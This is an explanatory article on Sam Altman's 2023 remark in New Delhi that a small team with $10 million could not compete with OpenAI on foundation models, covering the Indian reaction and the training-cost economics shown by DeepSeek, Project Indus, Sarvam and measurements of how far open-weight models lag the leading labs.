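# Sam Altman's 2023 remark that competing with OpenAI on foundation models was "totally hopeless"

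## What Altman was asked, what he answered, and how India responded

In June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American company OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training foundation models. These are large AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, that learn from a broad body of data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Altman was answering Rajan Anandan, an investor who had asked where a small Indian team with about $10 million might build something substantial. He immediately added that it was the team's job to try anyway.

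The remark set off an argument in India, which resumed in early 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results comparable with those of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The underlying economic question is how much money a newcomer needs to train a useful model, and whether that amount keeps out everyone except a few rich companies. Much of the Indian argument never reached this question because people disagreed about what Altman had said.

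### The exchange on 7 June 2023

Altman spoke in New Delhi during a tour of six countries. The Economic Times, an Indian business daily, hosted the event and billed it as a conversation with Satyan Gajwani, vice chairman of Times Internet, with questions from the audience. The subjects ranged from investor frenzy over generative AI to fears of mass unemployment.

Reports disagree about the date of the event. Prakash (2023), in *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too…*, put it on Thursday, 8 June. Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune ran on 7 June, put it on Wednesday and described Altman's meeting with Prime Minister Narendra Modi as still to come. Wednesday, 7 June is right, because a story published on the 7th could not include quotes from an event on the 8th.

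Anandan had run Google's business in India and South East Asia and was by then managing director of the venture capital firm Peak XV Partners, formerly Sequoia Capital India. Business Today's *Anand Mahindra defends OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's statement on India* (2023) gives the fullest wording of his question. He began with India's "very vibrant ecosystem" and asked whether Altman saw openings for an Indian startup to build foundation models. He then asked where a team with "three super-smart engineers having not 100, but USD 10 million each" could build "something truly substantial". As a startup investor, Anandan probably meant $10 million per team, which is how Altman took it, although "each" could also mean $10 million per engineer, or $30 million in total.

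Altman began his reply with "The way this works is", and said OpenAI would tell such a team that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He continued, "you shouldn't try, and it's your job to like try anyway". He then said, "And I believe both of those things," a sentence that many later retellings left out, and repeated his verdict in slightly softer terms, "I think it is pretty hopeless."

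Altman's opening words present the rest of his remark as part of a routine in which the established company tells the newcomer not to bother and the newcomer goes ahead regardless. He knew that routine from the newcomer's side, having been president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. But he also said he believed that competing was hopeless, so the word was not only a ritual taunt. He thought founders should try despite terrible odds.

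Altman also changed the question. Anandan had asked where a small team could do something substantial, and had not mentioned competing with OpenAI. Altman told him that such a team could not compete with OpenAI on foundation models, but suggested no alternative. That is a fair complaint, but hardly anyone made it at the time.

Altman's other remarks that week suggest that he was not dismissing India. At the same event, Phartiyal reported, he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", though he meant research to help governments integrate AI into services such as health care, not a state-built competitor to ChatGPT. He also conceded that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was "pretty good" at the top 20 languages but only "OK" at perhaps the top 100, a weakness that would later matter to Indian developers. According to NDTV, the Indian news broadcaster, he said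 that the first thing he would do in India was fund startups, whose quality he said had always amazed OpenAI.

### How the $10 million went missing

NDTV quoted Anandan's question without the part about engineers and money. In its version, he asks where a team from India "should start to actually build something truly substantial". NDTV introduced the question as being about whether India could build a tool such as ChatGPT, and later referred to Altman's "claims that India is not capable of building a tool like ChatGPT". The $10 million from the question appears further down in the article, in Altman's later correction.

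Shorter reports went further. *Totally hopeless but it's your job to try* (Goyal, 2023), a few lines on the news app Inshorts on 9 June, said Altman had called it hopeless for an Indian startup to try to build a model like ChatGPT at all. *'Taken out of context'* (Dixit, 2023) reported the correction and mentioned the $10 million near the top, but still paraphrased the original question as whether India had the capability to develop such a tool.

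Omitting the $10 million budget changed how readers understood the answer. An answer about what three engineers can do with that sum applies equally to engineers in Toronto or Lyon. Without the budget, the only distinguishing detail left in the question was that the engineers were Indian, so readers understandably took the answer to be about their nationality.

### Objectors and defenders

Anandan's own reply was good-humoured. He posted a clip of the exchange, thanked Altman for "the clear answer", and wrote that 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship had taught people never to underestimate the Indian entrepreneur. He ended with "We do intend to try", responding to the second half of Altman's answer.

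The better-known version of the story came from CP Gurnani, then chief executive of the IT services company Tech Mahindra. On 9 June he posted the video and wrote that Altman had called it "pretty hopeless for Indian companies to try and compete with them". He addressed Altman "from one CEO to another" and ended with "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED." His summary mentioned neither the budget nor foundation models. Dixit reported that Gurnani had given Business Today three examples of his company's record: a content-creation platform called Storicool, which dated from around 2015–16; a suite of AI products for businesses; and a chatbot. These were reasonable evidence that Tech Mahindra could build AI products, but Altman had not disputed that.

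The direct quarrel between the two men was short. Altman answered on Twitter on 10 June that people had taken him out of context, and that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million. Gurnani replied, "Thank you for clarifying. Point taken." Tech Mahindra nevertheless went on to build a language model, Project Indus.

Almost three months after the exchange, Wadhwa and Gupta (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI* that Altman had told a large Indian audience in January 2023 that the country was not capable of building a ChatGPT. They had the month wrong, and Altman's remark had been about a small team, not the whole country. They compared the remark with the landing of India's Chandrayaan-3 spacecraft on the Moon that August and called it a "Freudian slip" that revealed Silicon Valley's ignorance. They noted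 that Altman had since said the remark was taken out of context, but described this as recanting.

Wadhwa and Gupta argued that India should train its own large foundation model on public or properly licensed data and share it. They pointed out that Meta's Llama was already circulating as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run its trained parameters. Since computing was the bottleneck, they also wanted India to build a huge public cloud for training models and offer it at cost to startups and researchers. They put the price of training at "tens of millions of dollars for each model version". Anandan's hypothetical team could not have afforded that, so Wadhwa and Gupta agreed with Altman about the money even as they attacked his claim about India.

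Anand Mahindra, whose group includes Tech Mahindra, took Altman's side later in June. He had met Altman on the sidelines of a technology meeting at the White House and asked him about the challenge that Gurnani had accepted. He reported that Altman "reiterated that he'd been misunderstood" and was "far from sceptical about Indian abilities". Mahindra was relaying Altman's own account and added no argument, but he headed the group whose executive had led the response to Altman.

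The novelist and columnist Chetan Bhagat agreed with Altman on different grounds. In *Sam Altman isn't totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*, Bhagat (2023) mentioned the $10 million and Altman's clarification, but focused on Indian culture rather than money. He argued that bosses with fragile egos kill their juniors' ideas, society honours the old over the new, people study science to get stable jobs, investors prefer clones of successful Western companies, and unwelcome opinions get too little tolerance. "We can't compete on innovation," he concluded, and Altman was "kind of right". This may be fair social criticism, but it does not support Altman's remark, because Altman had not said that Indians could not innovate, and a bolder office culture does nothing to lower the price of computing. Bhagat also misquoted Altman as saying it was "completely hopeless to challenge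 us", which sounds more deliberate than the offhand original.

### What Altman said he had meant

Altman has explained the remark at least four times, and the explanations do not all agree.

Altman's narrowest statements on the subject were his two tweets of 10 June 2023. He wrote that Anandan had asked about taking on OpenAI with a budget of $10 million. He still believed that this was "not going to work", but pointed out that he had told people to try. He then called it "the wrong question" and said the right one was "what a startup can do that's never been done before". Only builders could answer that, he said, and he had no doubt that Indian startups would do such things. In the first tweet he was right about the budget, but the question had not been about competing with OpenAI; he had introduced that himself. The second tweet comes closest to the answer Anandan had been looking for,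 though Altman still did not name a field in which to look.

By Altman's next visit, in February 2025, DeepSeek had drawn attention to cheap training. Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, reported on his 5 February fireside chat with Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister. Altman said that his earlier comment had been about cost, at "a very specific time". He had thought, "and I still think", that it was expensive to stay on the frontier of pre-trained models. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. A frontier model is one at or near the best general capability available at the time. Altman said the field had since learned a lot about small models and about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said reasoning models, which work through a problem at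 length before answering, were "still expensive to train" but "doable". Vaishnaw answered with a comparison that Indian critics had been using since 2023, asking why India could not do the same with language models if it could run the Chandrayaan missions so cheaply.

Altman went much further in an interview published the next day, Hindustan Times' *AI Like The Wheel, Fire, Industrial Revolution, Farm Revolution* (2025). The editor, R Sukumar, asked about Altman's earlier statement that India was better off not trying to build a frontier model. Sukumar's version again left out the budget, and Altman did not correct it. He said frontier models were "super expensive to do" at the time, but now "you can do them at way lower costs", and India "will build great models". Firstpost, an Indian news site, called this a notable shift from his earlier position.

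The two conversations are hard to reconcile. Perhaps Altman was thinking of reasoning models and distilled models in the interview and spoke loosely. He also had good reason to be agreeable, since he was talking to a newspaper in what he had just called OpenAI's second-biggest market, where users had tripled in a year. The answer he gave beside Vaishnaw is the better guide to his view, because he made much the same point again a year later.

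That was in February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In his speech, Altman praised India's progress and called the country "well positioned to lead in AI". Padmanabhan (2026), in *'India well positioned to lead and shape AI', says Sam Altman*, presented this as a sharp turn from 2023, but the passages Padmanabhan reported did not mention the cost of a frontier model. Altman discussed that cost in an hour-long interview with Anant Goenka of the Indian Express. According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), a summary of the interview, he said that his $10 million comment had been about frontier models, not AI development in general, and that frontier models had only become more expensive since. He called India's narrower, specialised models "incredible" and said that an Indian company with enough funding could build at the frontier. The summary is loose (it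 dates the original remark to the previous year), but its account closely matches the 2023 tweets, though not the "way lower costs" of the Hindustan Times interview.

### Three claims in one quarrel

People on both sides confused three claims: that $10 million is not enough to train a rival to OpenAI's best model, that a small team cannot build any foundation model worth having, and that India cannot do it on any budget.

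Altman's case is strongest on the $10 million budget. Developers usually price training in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for one hour. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million buys five million GPU-hours, enough to run a thousand chips for about seven months. But the money also has to cover three engineers, as well as the experiments, failed attempts and data preparation that come before the final training run, which produces the released model. A team that takes a year to match today's best model will still be behind OpenAI, which will have spent that year and far more money on the next one. A team in any country would face these problems. "Hopeless" is a strong word, but telling founders the odds and then telling them to go ahead is ordinary startup advice.

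Altman's critics also had a serious case, which Wadhwa (2025) put most directly in *Breaking myths about India's AI capabilities*. He argued that building language models depends more on "focus, ingenuity, and leveraging local expertise" than on vast sums. As proof he offered Project Indus, a model for 40 Indian languages and dialects that Tech Mahindra had developed for under $5 million. He compared it to other Indian projects, such as the low-cost mission to Mars, that had succeeded on budgets outsiders thought too small. Over a billion people speak languages that American companies had served less well, as Altman's own assessment of GPT-4 implied. A model that serves them well is substantial even if it doesn't beat GPT-4 at anything else. In an earlier article, Wadhwa and Gupta also suspected that large technology companies gain when challengers stay away, so founders should discount what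 those companies tell them about their chances.

Wadhwa's example of Project Indus is a good reply to the claim about small teams, but it is less clear than either side allowed that Altman made that claim. He spoke of competing "with us", which suggests OpenAI's best work, but also of "training foundation models", a term that covers small and specialised models as well as the largest. Someone who had asked where a small team could build something substantial, and who heard only "totally hopeless", could reasonably conclude that he meant all foundation models. Since 2025 he has said explicitly that he does not. Wadhwa's example is weak evidence against the claim about $10 million, because nobody offered Project Indus as a rival to OpenAI's best model. Wadhwa also misdated the remark to June 2024, and he wrote that Altman had advised Indian engineers not to try, omitting that Altman told them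 in the same sentence to try anyway.

Gurnani's tweet, the Fortune article and most of the headlines were about India, as was Bhagat's column, which argued from the opposite side. But Altman is not quoted as saying that India could not compete on foundation models, and by 2026 he was saying that an Indian company with enough money could. Wadhwa also named two founders of the Indian software company Infosys as doubters. NR Narayana Murthy questioned whether India could build a large language model yet, saying it lacked large databases and a structured problem-solving mindset. Nandan Nilekani wanted the country to concentrate first on computing infrastructure and cloud services. Wadhwa accused all three men of underestimating India, though Nilekani was talking about priorities and Altman about a budget.

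## Whether $10 million is enough: DeepSeek, Project Indus and Sarvam

In January 2025 people in India began sharing the 2023 clip again as a failed prediction. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had just released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. People were also quoting a training cost of $5.6 million, little more than half the $10 million Anandan had mentioned. American share prices fell sharply.

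Altman replied on X late that month. He called R1 "an impressive model, particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He also promised better models from OpenAI and wrote that computing power mattered more than ever. He did not challenge the $5.6 million figure in those posts, although it was for a different DeepSeek model and covered only the final training run.

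### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek published the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a few weeks before it released R1. V3 is the general-purpose model from which the company made R1. Pre-training V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a variant of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. Extending how much text the model can handle at once took another 119,000. Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, took 5,000. The total was 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

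DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so nobody necessarily paid that rent. The figure puts a price on chip time and doesn't include salaries. DeepSeek also said that the total excludes its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. During post-training, the company taught V3 to reason partly by using a model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for that stage cannot also cover developing the R1 model.

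DeepSeek was open about which costs it had counted. Other people caused the confusion by comparing the price of one successful training run with Anandan's $10 million, which had to pay for a whole company.

### Why the run was so cheap

Most of the saving came from the design of the model. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or a piece of one). V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to the few it scores highest. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training V3 took about as much computing as training a 37-billion-parameter dense model. The design saved no memory, because the chips still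 have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the others get little training and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mostly on giving each expert an adjustable bonus, which the training software lowers after a step in which the expert had too much work and raises after one in which it had too little. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

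V3's developers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take up less memory and are faster to process. DeepSeek presented V3 as the first demonstration that this works for an extremely large model. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading American labs had trained this way for some time. DeepSeek's engineers also scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them. This particularly helps with H800s, which match the H100 in computing power but exchange data more slowly.

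Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to Meta's figures, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. That is 11 times V3's total, and would cost about $62 million at the same $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) judged Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse. It warned that the two models differ in their chips and in much else besides the mixture of experts. It preferred an older, better-controlled comparison, in which a mixture of experts trained about seven times faster than a dense model that used the same amount of computing per token.

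Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 10.9 times V3's 37 billion, and Meta trained it on roughly as much text. That ratio is close to the factor of 11, which suggests that DeepSeek's saving came mainly from using fewer parameters per token. The closeness is probably partly a coincidence, since the chips and number formats differed.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, reached a similar conclusion more formally. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computing it needs. Press applied them to V3's published dimensions and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. (Press's cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chip time.) Press concluded that V3 is especially economical but still follows the known scaling laws. The calculation relies on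 DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it can't independently verify the reported GPU-hours. Still, the close match makes it less likely that the company invented them, as some people had suspected.

### R1 and the chips behind it

The cost of R1 became public only in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used 101,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, a preliminary model that learned to reason by trial and error, 5,000 on creating training examples, and 41,000 on R1 itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) notes that this does not include the cost of the base model. The final runs for both together cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also excludes trials on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used older A100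 chips.

Patel and colleagues had guessed in January that DeepSeek was withholding the amount of computing used for R1 because a large number would reveal how many chips it really had. The number turned out to be small, at least for the runs DeepSeek counted. Their estimates for the company as a whole were better founded. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and had a total server cost of around $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate the clusters. They compared the $6 million headline figure to calling one part on a bill of materials the cost of the whole product.

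The $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and the two used them for trading and serving users as well as for research. The figure is also an outsider's estimate. But even if it is several times too high, DeepSeek is a poor comparison for Anandan's three engineers. It had about 150 employees and reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million a year. Eight people on that salary would use up $10 million in a year, leaving nothing for computing.

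More recent figures are lower for 2025 but much higher for 2026. In August 2026, The Information reported on the company's finances, citing unnamed sources, in *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. These sums cover rented servers and purchased chips for all purposes, not just research. Even the 2025 figure is about 17 times Anandan's budget.

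DeepSeek did compete with OpenAI, and matched it on some tests. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%, but on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. OpenAI had already shown results from o3, o1's stronger successor. Matching o1 on mathematics at this price was remarkable, but DeepSeek spent more than $10 million.

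### How far $10 million would go

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For OpenAI, they had an earlier estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models each company had released, then divided it by the company's research compute spending.

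Applying those shares to V3's final run and to a $10 million budget gives a sense of scale, but it does not show what DeepSeek actually spent.

| Share taken from | Final runs as share of research compute | Research compute implied by a $5.6 million final run | Final run that $10 million of research compute allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $58 million | $1.0 million |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | $45 million | $1.2 million |
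| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | $25 million | $2.3 million |

On these numbers, a team with $10 million could afford a final run between about a sixth and two-fifths the size of V3's. That is enough to train a real model. Sanderson and colleagues thought a mixture of experts helps mainly above a certain training scale, and even the smallest of these runs, at $1.0 million, would be above it. But the model would not match V3, let alone whatever OpenAI was selling by then.

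The MiniMax row is the least certain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two, but Denain and Wu regard that figure as a lower bound.

A more basic objection is that a newcomer doesn't need to repeat everyone else's experiments. It can read DeepSeek's papers, copy what worked and put more of its money into the final run. Denain and Wu expected to see this in companies behind the frontier, but they left the question open because MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai doesn't. The objection is surely right to some degree, but copying would have to save a lot. To repeat V3's run on $10 million, a team would have to put 56% of all its money into that one run and get it right, while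 none of the three companies put even a quarter of its research compute into final runs.

The calculation is also generous because it treats the whole $10 million as money for chips. According to Epoch AI, research compute made up about 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of the year. Over those periods, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and Z.ai spent $72 million. Three engineers would cost far less, but their pay would still have to come out of the $10 million.

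DeepSeek's example does help Altman's critics in another way. V3 is an open-weight model, so a small team can skip the cost of pre-training and add reasoning to V3, as DeepSeek did, for a few hundred thousand dollars of final training. Even if that were only a tenth of the total spent on research compute, the total would be about $3 million, which leaves room for wages in Anandan's budget. This is consistent with Altman's remark in February 2025 that reasoning models were "doable". The team would be building on someone else's foundation model, which is not quite what he called hopeless in 2023. But Anandan had asked where a small team could build something substantial, and by early 2025 adding reasoning to an open model was a decent answer.

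### What Indian developers built

The claim that a small team cannot build any worthwhile foundation model needs a different test, because the model does not have to match OpenAI's best. Project Indus, the Tech Mahindra model that Wadhwa cited against Altman, is the cheaper of the two Indian examples, and Gurnani too put its cost at under $5 million. It has roughly a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, while V3 uses 37 billion for each token. A model as small as Indus cannot compete with OpenAI's on general knowledge, mathematics or coding.

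Indus might compete in Hindi and its dialects, including some that the large American models were trained on little of. Its low price doesn't show whether it does. To find out, speakers of those dialects would have to compare its answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. If Indus lost, it would show only that a small team can finish a training run, which Altman never denied. If it won even in a few dialects, Wadhwa would have a good example of something substantial built for half of Anandan's budget.

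Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, was much more ambitious. In 2025 the Indian government chose it to build a sovereign model, meaning one that India controls, and gave it access to 4,096 H100 chips. A core team of about 15 people trained two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam presented them in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit where Altman praised India's progress. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and the larger one uses roughly a tenth of its parameters on each token.

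Sarvam's team of fifteen is good evidence that training a foundation model does not take a huge staff, but it does not show that $10 million is enough. At $2 an hour, 4,096 chips cost almost $200,000 a day, so Anandan's $10 million would have rented them for about seven weeks. The government's subsidy for the computing came to about ₹99 crore, or roughly $11 million, which alone exceeds that budget. Sarvam had also raised $41 million from private investors in 2023. One of them was Peak XV, where Anandan works, so he did end up backing a team that tried, though it had several times the money he had described to Altman.

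In its own published tests, Sarvam compared the 105-billion-parameter model with open-weight models of similar size, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That comparison is fair, but narrower than one with OpenAI's flagship models. An Indian company that wants to run a model on its own machines can now choose between Sarvam's and a free one from OpenAI, and Sarvam's best argument is that it built its models for Indian languages from the start. Altman had conceded that GPT-4 was weak in smaller languages, so Indian languages were always the most likely area for a small Indian team to win customers from OpenAI.

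## Whether cheaper developers can keep up with the leading labs

DeepSeek and Sarvam each showed that a newcomer can train a good model, but staying competitive is harder because the leaders keep improving. By the time DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, OpenAI had already shown o3. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, have lately released a leading model every 51 days on average, down from 120 days in the period that began with o1. A challenger that wants to keep up has to repeat DeepSeek's achievement several times a year.

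### Cheap copying against a tenfold disadvantage

Followers benefit from seeing what works. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, other developers work out how it did it, and the gap closes. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's preview version of o1 across a range of tests. Developers then turned to agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

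Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves from one period to the next. That is a lot to conclude from three periods, especially since 4.8 months and six months are both more than half of 8.5. They also measured how long followers took to match the first strong model of each period, rather than the latest one. By the time GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

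Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that cheaper developers will find it hard to keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A better training method does not shrink that ratio if both sides adopt it, so cheaper developers need something that helps them much more than it helps the leaders.

Cheaper developers could keep up by inventing better methods. Scarce computing power pushes a company to use it more efficiently, and trying an untested idea in a small training run risks less money than trying it in a huge one. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and some inventions help more at larger scale. The leading labs can also pay researchers more. Junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thought the richer labs were, if anything, more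 likely to invent faster.

Copying a method is cheaper than inventing it, because researchers publish, gossip and change employers, and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leading labs can read DeepSeek's papers too, and staff move in both directions. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead.

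Epoch AI found distillation the most convincing of the three explanations. It guessed that training on a leader's outputs could make up for having several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It called its evidence limited and did not rule out that a breakthrough could let a poorer lab compete at the frontier.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure the gap in months by finding when a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, first matched an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about seven index points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the figure to four months and eight points for the period since January. The one-month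 change is too small to show much of a trend.

Other measures give quite different answers, even for the same model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models on reasoning tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the lag at 2.2 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag of about eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking skills, and its results fell in between.

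| How the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro was measured | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as read by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate for reasoning | better than GPT-5.2, just short of GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
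| AISI, long simulated attack | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| CAISI's own set of benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% to 100%. These tests are too easy to separate the two models. On a set of abstract puzzles that developers could not freely download, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%.

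Developers can practise for public benchmarks, deliberately or by training on similar tasks, so followers tend to look stronger on those than on private ones. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones because they want to appear close behind, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. AISI, however, thought it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

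All these figures compare released models, so they understate the leading labs' advantage when those labs delay releasing a model. Cloutier and colleagues counted 114 days from the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model, which they assumed was in mid-February 2026, to the company's release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. That is nearly as long as the lag that Edwards and Emberson reported in May.

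Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites that users see. But Moonshot acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed both rivals overall and that users would notice the difference. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 could score higher than Fable 5 on their own combination of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

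The two government institutes found a much larger gap in hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

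Autumn figures for particular skills also show a gap of more than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind in September at judging furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months behind in October at hacking, where GLM-5.3 was the best of them. AISI had put the hacking gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI has not updated its general figure since May. For general ability, four to eight months is a fair summary, and the higher end is more credible because it comes from tests that are harder to practise for.

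### The rising cost of staying close

A lag of a few months can hide a steep rise in what followers have to spend. A common estimate of the computing needed for pre-training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V4 Pro has 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly three times as many.

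At V3's cost per operation, pre-training V4 Pro would have cost about $16 million. That alone is more than Anandan's entire budget, though newer chips may have lowered the actual cost.

A developer that accepts a smaller model needs less computing. V4 Flash, which DeepSeek released alongside V4 Pro, uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter fewer than V3. DeepSeek reports that Flash matches GPT-5.2 on reasoning when given enough reasoning time, although it is weaker on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Reaching a given standard takes less computing than it used to, which fits Altman's "way lower costs" of February 2025. But the computing needed to stay near the best models is rising, which fits his later remark that frontier models had only become more expensive.

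Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, over four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Of these, 104 billion are active for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. If Moonshot used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, pre-training K3 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, six times V3's total. Moonshot says better design made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2, and the company evidently used that improvement to build a stronger model rather than to save money.

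The leading labs are spending far more. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025 and 5,000 times Anandan's $10 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Both companies' figures include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and the same split in 2026 would leave about $25 billion for research.

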